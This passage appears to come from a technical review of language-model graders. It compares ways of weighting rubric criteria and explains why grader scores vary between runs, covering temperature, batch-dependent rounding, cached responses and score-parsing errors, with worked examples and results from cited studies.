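Shen and colleagues tested the weights on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, math and code, GPT-4o picked the better answer 70.0% of the time with equal weights, 72.4% with weights assigned by a model, and 73.3% with the discounted weights. The three weightings ranked in the same order on a second, much larger benchmark and with a second grader.

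Improving the criteria made far more difference than changing the weights. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no criteria, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model wrote from the question alone. The refined criteria raised its accuracy to 70.0% before any weighting.

### Comparing criteria two at a time

Yang and colleagues propose Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, in which a model only judges which of two criteria matters more and never gives a number.

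The prompt contains the task, the full list of criteria and the pair to compare, but none of the texts. The model can answer that the first criterion matters more, that the second does, or that neither does. Because the order of the pair can affect the answer, the program repeats the call with the pair reversed and counts a preference only if both answers agree. Three criteria therefore require six calls, two for each of the three pairs.

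The program next records the results in a matrix. If criterion $i$ is more important than criterion $j$, the entry $a_{ij}$ is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ and $a_{ji}$ is $1/\alpha$. If neither is more important, or the two answers disagree, both entries are 1. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 2, and that the model considers descriptiveness and actionability equally important and both more important than readability. With the aspects in that order, the matrix is

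$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the *principal eigenvector* of this matrix. This is the set of positive weights, adding up to one, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant:

$$A\mathbf{w} = \lambda\mathbf{w}$$

Here the solution is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the same weights as in the running example. The first row gives $0.4 + 0.4 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, which is three times 0.4, and the last row gives $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6$, which is three times 0.2, so $\lambda$ is 3.

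$\lambda$ also shows whether the comparisons contradict each other. It equals the number of criteria, $K$, when a set of weights fits every comparison perfectly, and is larger otherwise. The program calculates $(\lambda - K)/(K - 1)$ and divides it by the average of the same quantity for random matrices of the same size, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. If the result, called the *consistency ratio*, is above a threshold, the program shows the model its earlier answers and reasons and has it compare all the pairs again. The program keeps the new matrix only if its ratio is lower.

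| Model's judgments, with a ratio of 2 | Descriptiveness | Actionability | Readability | λ | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness and actionability equal, both above readability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Actionability above descriptiveness, both above readability | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Descriptiveness above actionability, actionability above readability, readability above descriptiveness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.50 | 0.43 |

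The second set of judgments is sensible but still has a ratio above zero. If actionability counts twice as much as descriptiveness, and descriptiveness twice as much as readability, then actionability should count four times as much as readability, but the matrix can only record a 2. The third set is circular, and the method falls back on equal weights. With a threshold of 0.1, only the third set would lead to a second round.

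A weakness of the method is that the comparisons only rank the aspects by importance, while $\alpha$ determines how much more one counts than another. In the first row of the table, X and Y tie, but the designer can change that result without any change in the model's judgments. If $\alpha$ is 3, the weights become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and Y wins. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, they become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and X wins.

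### Results on six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods on six sets of answer pairs. Every method used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts, so only the weights differed. The figures are the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher total, with ties counting as half.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Assigned directly by a model | Discounted for overlap | Pairwise comparisons |
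|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

Weights from pairwise comparisons did best on all six benchmarks, but they beat equal weights by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Weights that a model assigned directly did worse than equal weights on both chat benchmarks. Averaging several sets of such weights, as *DeepResearch Bench* does, beat using a single set on five of the six benchmarks.

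Yang and colleagues chose the ratio $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. This tuning could easily explain their method's small leads of 0.2 and 0.3 points over the overlap method on ResearchQA and hard chat. It probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because every ratio they tried from 2 upward beat the overlap method on average across four benchmarks. The result also depends somewhat on which model gives the verdicts. With GPT-4.1-mini giving them, pairwise comparisons scored 0.580 on ResearchQA, just below the 0.583 for equal weights.

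The benefit seems to come from making each comparison in a separate call. When the model compared all the pairs in one call, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Long checklists require many separate calls. A list of 20 criteria needs 380 per round, and GPT-4.1 read between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens per example on average. With three fixed aspects, the organization would need only six calls in total, or twelve if the first round produced contradictions.

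The weights also made a difference in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models with the weighted totals as rewards and tested each model on five measures from three benchmarks. Pairwise weights beat equal weights on all 15 results, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, the smallest model won 16.7% of its comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with pairwise weights. However, GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the trained models, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

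### Letting the grader do the weighing

The designer can avoid choosing a formula by showing the grader all the criteria and asking for one overall score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes weighting, which rescales each criterion's contribution, from aggregation, which determines how scores are converted and combined. Asking for an overall score leaves both to the grader.

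*Rubrics as Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weighted sum over criteria or the grader's single score from 1 to 10 as the reward. For the weighted sum, a model labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Training on the single score worked better overall, and the study describes fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

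Another test in *Rubrics as Rewards* suggests that the importance labels contributed little. A model trained with the complete rubrics scored 37.2% on a set of HealthBench questions, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the minor criteria evidently helped.

Li, Liu and colleagues gave models the finished aspect scores and asked them to produce overall scores. Leaving out ties, these overall scores agreed with people less often than the calculated totals did in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. For ChatGPT on one set of summaries, agreement was 44%, compared with 64% for the calculated totals.

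The two studies gave their models different tasks, though. One had the model combine finished scores, which is mostly arithmetic, and the models of 2023 did that poorly. The grader in *Rubrics as Rewards* judged the text itself, so it could consider how badly an answer failed a criterion, which a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. An overall score may therefore be more accurate, but nobody can see what trade-offs produced it.

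*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a way to keep the formula but limit trade-offs. A group of criteria counts as a single item, which an answer earns only by meeting all of them. Meeting the easy criteria in the group then can't make up for missing a critical one.

### The case for equal weights

Statisticians and psychologists had a similar debate long before language models. Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that replacing optimal weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly, provided that the predictors are on a common scale and are scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome. Equal weights also have no estimation error, whereas weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect noise in that sample.

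Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed cases where experts predicted outcomes such as students' grades. Simple formulas, including ones with equal weights, often predicted better than the experts. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which factors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

A recent experiment with graders points the same way. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined them:

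| Way of combining the verdicts | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights based on a model's importance ratings | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| The same, with the discount for overlap | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Combined in stages, by groups of related criteria | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| In stages, with the discount for overlap | 72.5% | 71.3% |

No method was consistently better than the first. This conflicts with Shen and colleagues' finding that the overlap discount beat model-assigned weights every time, though only by about one point. The experiment can't show that weights are useless, because its starting point already used importance ratings from 1 to 5 and it didn't test equal weights. But it suggests that refining reasonable weights further brings little improvement.

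The older argument for equal weights is also limited, because Wainer and Dawes were concerned with predicting an outcome that someone could later check. If an organization values actionability twice as much as readability, equal weights would misrepresent its priorities, even if they predicted some other outcome well.

### When weights change a ranking

The correlation between two weighted totals shows how similarly they rank a set of texts. For standardized aspect scores with correlation matrix $R$, and two sets of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, it is

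$$r = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top R\,\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}^\top R\,\mathbf{w})(\mathbf{v}^\top R\,\mathbf{v})}}$$

The table compares three sets of weights with equal weights, assuming that every pair of aspects has the same correlation.

| Weights | Aspects uncorrelated | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
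| 30 criteria: ten at 0.08 and twenty at 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The organization's weights would rank most reports much as equal weights do, even if the aspects were unrelated. Weights make a real difference when they are very unequal and the aspects are only weakly correlated. Having few aspects increases that difference, but only if they are somewhat correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, spreading the same imbalance over 30 aspects raises agreement with equal weights from 0.92 to 0.99, but with uncorrelated aspects it stays at 0.71.

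The last column is less reassuring than it looks. When aspect scores are as highly correlated as Feuer and colleagues found, almost any weights produce the same ranking, but only because the grader has barely distinguished the aspects.

Two texts with close totals can still change places when the overall ranking is stable. X (4, 3, 5) beats Y (4, 4, 3) whenever readability has more than half the weight of actionability, and the methods in this section disagree about whether it does:

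| Source of the weights | Weights | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.00 | 3.67 | X |
| The organization | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 3.80 | 3.80 | Tie |
| Discounted for overlap | 0.31, 0.31, 0.39 | 4.08 | 3.61 | X |
| Pairwise, actionability first, ratio of 2 | 0.31, 0.49, 0.20 | 3.70 | 3.80 | Y |
| Pairwise, first two equal, ratio of 3 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 3.71 | 3.86 | Y |

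If every possible set of weights were equally likely, X would win two-thirds of the time. If the organization is sure only that actionability matters more than readability, Y wins with two-thirds of the remaining sets of weights. Other comparisons depend much less on the weights. A report with scores of 5, 4 and 4 beats X unless readability has more than half of the total weight, which nobody at the organization would propose. The organization can rank that report above X with confidence, but it should treat X and Y as tied unless someone can defend a more exact trade-off between actionability and readability.

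## Why does the same text get different scores on different runs?

The organization graded reports X and Y once, and both got 3.8. On a second run, X might get 3.4 and Y 4.0. Most of this variation comes from how a language model selects words, and some comes from the computers that run it. The program around the grader can also introduce differences that didn't come from the grader, or hide real ones.

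### Sampling and temperature

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a number called a *logit*. A function called the *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the software then draws a token at random using those probabilities. The temperature $T$ divides the logits first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability.

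Suppose the logits for the scores 3, 4 and 5 are 0, 0.92 and 0.41. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.5 and 1.5. Dividing them by their sum, 5, gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them, which squares the exponentials to 1, 6.25 and 2.25. Their sum is 9.5, so the probabilities become about 0.11, 0.66 and 0.24. The formula can't divide by 0, so at temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest logit.

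| Temperature | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 4.06 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 4.13 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 4.06 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |

A lower temperature makes the scores more consistent between runs, but not more accurate. At temperature 0, the grader always gives a 4, and the score doesn't show that a 5 was more likely than a 3. A grader that assigns a probability of 0.51 to a 4 and 0.49 to a 3 would also give a 4 every time, even though the two scores are almost equally likely.

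### Variation that starts in the reasoning

The calculation above covers only one token. A grader that reasons before scoring may first write a few hundred others, and the software draws each of those at random too. If each of 200 tokens has a 1% chance of not being the most likely one, 87% of runs will contain at least one less likely token. Most of these tokens will be harmless, such as a synonym, but some will change the reasoning that follows.

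The short factory report about Line 3 gives a deadline for replacing the belt but doesn't name anyone to do it. Suppose a grader assessing its actionability starts with the deadline in 60% of runs, and then gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 otherwise. In the other 40% it starts with the missing name, and gives a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 4 otherwise. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 among runs with the same starting point, but 0.49 across all runs, because the two starting points usually lead to different scores.

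Lowering the temperature for the score token alone would not help here. The grader would give a 4 in 60% of runs and a 3 in 40%, and the standard deviation would still be 0.49. The lower temperature has to apply to the reasoning as well.

For the same reason, the narrow score distributions that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured after reasoning don't show that repeated runs would agree.

When a grader scores several aspects in one call, they all depend on the same text. A run that begins by praising the report may give higher scores for descriptiveness, actionability and readability together. This matters for the weighted total. If each aspect score has a standard deviation of 0.70 between runs and the three vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of

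$$0.70 \times \sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.42$$

If the three scores always rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is 0.70. Real graders probably fall in between. Scoring each aspect in a separate call should therefore give steadier totals, even if each aspect score varies as much as before.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Scores can change between runs even at temperature 0, which in theory removes all of this variation. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found that most of five graders still changed their scores at this setting, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that two OpenAI graders still sometimes switched their choice between two answers.

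Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, studied the problem with multiple-choice questions. They gave eight sets of questions to five models ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed *seed*, the starting value for a program's random numbers. These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Questions | Same answer in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs |
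|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College math | 50.0% | 0% |

Different wording often led to the same answer, but on college math GPT-4o changed its answer to half the questions at least once. Across all models and tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst of ten supposedly identical runs.

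The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers to produce each logit, so a different order can change the logit slightly.

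Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that a popular explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, a graphics chip works on many parts of a sum at once, and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. But repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time. The result for a single row of numbers did change when the chip processed that row together with 2,047 others.

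A server for a popular model processes requests from many users together, in a *batch*. The software splits its sums differently for large and small batches because this is faster, and the split affects the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so the rounding in one person's request depends on how many other people are using the model, but not on what they send. The order of the additions can also depend on how the server divides a long prompt, or on how much of the prompt it has already processed and stored.

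Thinking Machines Lab then measured the effect on written answers by giving an open model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

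Tiny changes in the logits matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. If a grader gives its score directly, rounding would rarely change that score when the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, but it could when they have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499. A grader that reasons before scoring makes many more close choices, any of which can change the rest of the answer. Atil and colleagues also found that longer answers were less stable, which fits this explanation. However, harder questions may also lead to longer answers, so length may not be the only reason.

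Two of their side experiments also fit the explanation. A small Llama model gave identical results across runs on their own chips without the usual speed optimizations. A GPT-3.5 model they had trained further was more stable than the original, and they suggest this is because its requests were not batched with other users' requests. The extra training could also have made the model more stable by raising the probability of its most likely answers.

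### Seeds, experts and deterministic software

A fixed seed makes a program draw the same sequence of random numbers each time. It has no effect at temperature 0, where the program draws no random numbers. At higher temperatures it removes most of the randomness, but rounding differences can still change the score. Suppose the program gives a 3 whenever its random number is below the probability of a 3. If that number is 0.20003, a rounding difference that moves the probability from 0.20000 to 0.20005 changes the score to a 3.

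Researchers have also suspected *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many specialized parts of the network. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) lists this design as one possible cause of variation at temperature 0, along with rounding and unreliable chips. Tokens from different requests may compete for the same experts, so other people's requests could affect where a token goes. This may happen on some servers, but it can be avoided. Thinking Machines Lab tested a mixture-of-experts model, and its output became fully repeatable once the order of the additions was fixed.

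An organization that runs an open model itself can now get identical answers from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab released its code with a demonstration for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another such program. Deterministic mode is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. A different chip or software version can still change the answers.

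A deterministic grader gives the same answer on every run, which is useful when an auditor needs to reproduce a score or a developer is looking for a fault. But repeating the run doesn't show how close the grader was to giving a different score.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Many users of the strongest models can no longer set the temperature to 0. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran at an enforced temperature of 1.0, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ran at 0. When they repeated identical requests, 14% of Luna's verdicts changed, and the higher temperature probably contributed. Comparing these graders' consistency would therefore partly compare their temperatures.

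Setting the temperature to 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on Claude models before Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Starting with Opus 4.7, the guide adds, requests with any temperature other than the default return an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit the setting, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1.0 as the only value that model accepts on Amazon's service.

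OpenAI's models are less uniform in whether they accept a temperature setting. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that reasoning models generally don't allow the setting, but that GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning effort is "none". The evidence for the GPT-6 models is thinner. EvoLink, a vendor, lists temperature and token probabilities among the settings that GPT-6 Astra rejects. OpenAI offers an effort level of "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so Terra may accept a temperature in that mode, which a designer can check with a single request.

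A fixed temperature of 1 is less of a problem for a designer who plans to average several runs, because at that temperature the average estimates the expected score.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used three runs of GPT-5, which didn't allow a temperature setting, to write test cases for software requirements. About 96% of the test cases were valid in every run, but the number of valid cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. An overall result can therefore look very stable even when individual results vary.

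A request for temperature 0 may also have no effect. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that it ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. Agno's *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output* describes the fix for a bug in its software library. The library had treated a temperature of 0 as if the user had set nothing, so Claude ran at its default of nearly 1.0. Researchers who used that model through OpenRouter, or the Agno library before the fix, could report a temperature of 0 without knowing that it had not been applied.

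Comparing several long answers to the same prompt is a rough way to check whether the temperature is 0. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the answers at temperature 0 all began with the same 102 tokens. If a model's answers differ in their first few words, the temperature is probably not 0, unless the model does hidden reasoning first.

### Stored responses

A service that passes requests to a model may store the answer and return it again when it receives the same request. This saves money, but a test of consistency between runs then compares an answer with itself.

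In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand's (2026) study of 350,000 scores, nine graders scored each answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last character, and the estimated variation between runs was zero. Anand found that the repeats were copies, not fresh responses, because the program had recorded the identifier that comes with every response. Two fresh responses have different identifiers, even if their text is the same.

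Anyone who kept only the scores could easily have missed that the answers were stored copies, because three scores of 4 in a row are plausible. Saving the full text of each answer provides a second check, since three identical paragraphs of explanation are not plausible at a temperature of 1. Adding a run number to each prompt could also avoid stored copies, but the prompts would no longer be identical, and the number itself might affect the score.

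Some providers store prompts and charge less for repeated instructions. This doesn't prevent a fair test of consistency, because the model still writes a new answer each time.

### Scores that the program misreads

The program can also record a score that the grader didn't give. For example, a grader might write "4 of the 5 recommendations have no deadline, so actionability is 2". A program that takes the first number records a 4. If the next run puts the score first, the program records a 2, so the recorded scores differ by two points even though the grader gave a 2 both times. Lau found that graders sometimes departed from the required format, which led to wrong or invalid scores even when their judgments were similar.

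Atil and colleagues' results may include some errors of this kind. Their program extracted the answers with many fixed rules, and they warn that this limits how well it would work on new output.

Newer models can also fail to return a score because they reason before answering. Designers often set a low limit on the length of the answer, since a score needs only a few tokens, but reasoning counts toward the same limit. In Anand's study, some reasoning models used up the limit and returned nothing. They dropped out of the panel without an error message, although the study's design still listed them. Anthropic warns of the same problem with Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning users can't turn off. Even an instruction to answer without deliberating doesn't stop the reasoning at medium effort or above.

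A program that always reads the first block of a response can also fail to find the score. Claude Opus 5 may put one or more blocks of reasoning before the text, and these blocks are empty when the reasoning is hidden. Anthropic recommends selecting blocks by type instead of position.

How the program handles a failed run can matter more than the failure itself. If it records a missing descriptiveness score for report X as 0, X's total falls from 3.8 to 2.2. If it leaves the run out, as Rao and Callison-Burch did with calls that gave no usable verdict, the total is unaffected, but the remaining runs may not be typical. A grader may run out of tokens most often on the reports that are hardest to judge, and leaving those runs out would make it look more consistent than it is. Counting the failures for each report would show whether this is happening.

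## How much do scores vary, and what does temperature change?

Published estimates of run-to-run variation differ widely. Some graders give most texts the same rating in all five of five runs, while others change some of their verdicts about half the time. Part of this gap reflects real differences between graders, and the rest comes from which texts researchers chose and how they measured consistency.

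### Three measures of consistency

Suppose the organization in the running example has one grader score the actionability of four reports, five times each:

| Report | Scores in five runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| X | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Y | 4, 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4.0 | 0.63 | 40% |
| Z | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0% |

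The *standard deviation* measures how far a report's scores typically are from their mean. Here it averages 0.26 points. It is easy to interpret, but a value of 0.5 is a much larger spread on a scale from 1 to 5 than on a scale from 1 to 100.

The *flip rate* is the share of runs that do not give the most common result. Yagubyan uses it for choices between two answers, where there are no scores to average. It can understate how often two runs disagree. If a grader prefers one answer in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two separate runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, because either run can be the exception.

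*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores for the same report, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the table, including scores for different reports. The squared difference is a common measure of disagreement for numerical scores. X's five scores form ten pairs, and four of those pairs differ by one point, so X's average is 0.4. Y's average is 1.0, and W and Z both average 0, so $D_o$ is 0.35. $D_e$ is 2.84, so alpha is 0.88. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement.

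Percentage agreement doesn't correct for chance. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's example, a label applies to 95% of the texts. Two graders that assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance, and alpha would be about −0.05. On one real set of chatbot comparisons, agreement among people was 83% by simple accuracy, but alpha was only 0.48.

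Alpha also depends on how much the texts differ. Suppose all four reports deserved about a 4. The grader gives W and Z a 4 every time, gives X a 4 four times and a 5 once, and gives Y the same scores as before. Every standard deviation and flip rate is the same as in the table, but $D_e$ falls to 0.31 and alpha to −0.13. Alpha falls because the reports are now so alike that the grader's random variation is as large as the differences between them. Alpha therefore measures how well repeated scores tell a particular set of texts apart. The standard deviation is the better guide to how far a single score might be from the grader's average.

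### Studies of repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on several tasks. In one of them, SummaC, the grader labels news summaries as factually consistent with the original article or not. Alpha on this task was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. Adding more runs did not change these values significantly, which makes sense because alpha measures the agreement between individual runs, however many there are.

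The graders were less consistent when they chose between two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for the DeepSeek model and 0.56 for Qwen. Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the conversations.

Yagubyan used far more runs on a much smaller set of texts. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to the same question 50 times at temperature 1, for 29 questions. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the average hides big differences between questions:

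| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

The flip rate can exceed 50% because the graders could also declare a tie.

Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run. The true figure is probably closer to one in five, because the first run may be the unusual one. The flip rate averaged 2.9% on the 14 steadier questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Applying the formula for two separate runs to each group gives about 21% overall.

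Some of these flips may come from the order of the answers rather than from randomness in the grader. The program changed the order of the two answers from run to run, so a grader that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate near 50%.

The same two models also scored each answer alone from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, so if each answer were scored once and got a 9 and an 8, that would be weak evidence that the first is better. Yagubyan estimates that variation between runs made up 45% of the total variance in scores. These answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so that share would probably be much smaller for an ordinary mix of good and bad texts.

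The widest comparison of models is *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 models rated short explanations of why a streaming service recommended a movie. Each model rated the explanations five times at a temperature of 0.3, scoring six qualities, including persuasiveness and transparency, from 1 to 5.

Gemma 3, Mistral Large 3 and Phi-4 gave identical ratings in over 70% of cases, with an average standard deviation below 0.16. Eight of the 14 models gave identical ratings in fewer than half of cases. MiniMax M2.5 was the least consistent, with identical ratings in 16% of cases and an average standard deviation of 0.51. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and MiniMax M2.5 has 229 billion.

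In the running example, the weighted total would vary much more with some of these models than with others. If each aspect score had a standard deviation of 0.51, the total's standard deviation would be between 0.31 and 0.51, depending on how strongly the three scores are correlated. With one of the steadier models, it would be at most 0.16.

### Consistency by aspect

The same grader's alpha can differ widely between aspects. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had their models score the SummEval news summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had high alphas for coherence and consistency but very low ones for fluency. Llama's alpha for fluency was also low, though higher than theirs. Alpha alone can't show whether the fluency scores changed a lot between runs or the summaries were too similar in fluency for the graders to tell them apart.

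Lau measured standard deviations, which avoids this ambiguity. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers that a company's internal chatbot had given to real users. The models scored each answer from 0 to 1 on relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Completeness scores varied most between runs, and relevance scores varied least for most of the models.

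One of the chatbot's answers shows why completeness may be difficult to grade. When a user asked for a diagram, the chatbot explained why it could not provide one. The Gemini grader gave the answer a 1 for completeness because the explanation was full, while a GPT grader gave it 0.5 because the chatbot didn't suggest any alternatives. Both readings of completeness are reasonable. If the rubric doesn't specify which to use, a single grader might also switch between them from run to run.

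Averages can hide a few very unstable scores. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score in nearly every run, but it switched between 0 and 1 for a few. If a company used these scores to decide which answers a person should check, those few answers would be checked or skipped at random.

In the running example, descriptiveness resembles completeness and readability resembles fluency, so there is no clear reason to expect steady scores for either. Descriptiveness is the bigger concern because it has twice the weight. A rubric that lists what a full description must include would leave less room for interpretation.

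A reference answer or reasoning before scoring can also make scores more consistent between runs. Yamauchi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on EvalBiasBench, which includes faulty answers that appeal to graders' known biases. With criteria and a reference answer in the prompt, alpha over five runs was about 0.86, with or without reasoning. When they removed the reference answer, alpha fell to 0.65 if GPT-4o gave its score directly but stayed at 0.87 if it reasoned first. Reasoning involves many more random choices, but here it evidently led most runs to the same conclusion.

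### Temperature and the spread of scores

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of how temperature affects a grader's scores for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A model first rewrote neutral answers in several steps, making them increasingly flattering or increasingly dismissive. The grader then scored 30 answers (ten neutral, ten from the flattering extreme and ten from the dismissive extreme) five times at each of three temperatures.

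| Temperature | Average standard deviation | Median standard deviation | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The average spread grew about fifteenfold between temperatures 0 and 1. But the median spread at 0.5 was still zero, so at least half of the answers got the same score in all five runs. All of the variation at that setting therefore came from a minority of answers, much as most of the flips in Yagubyan's study came from a minority of questions.

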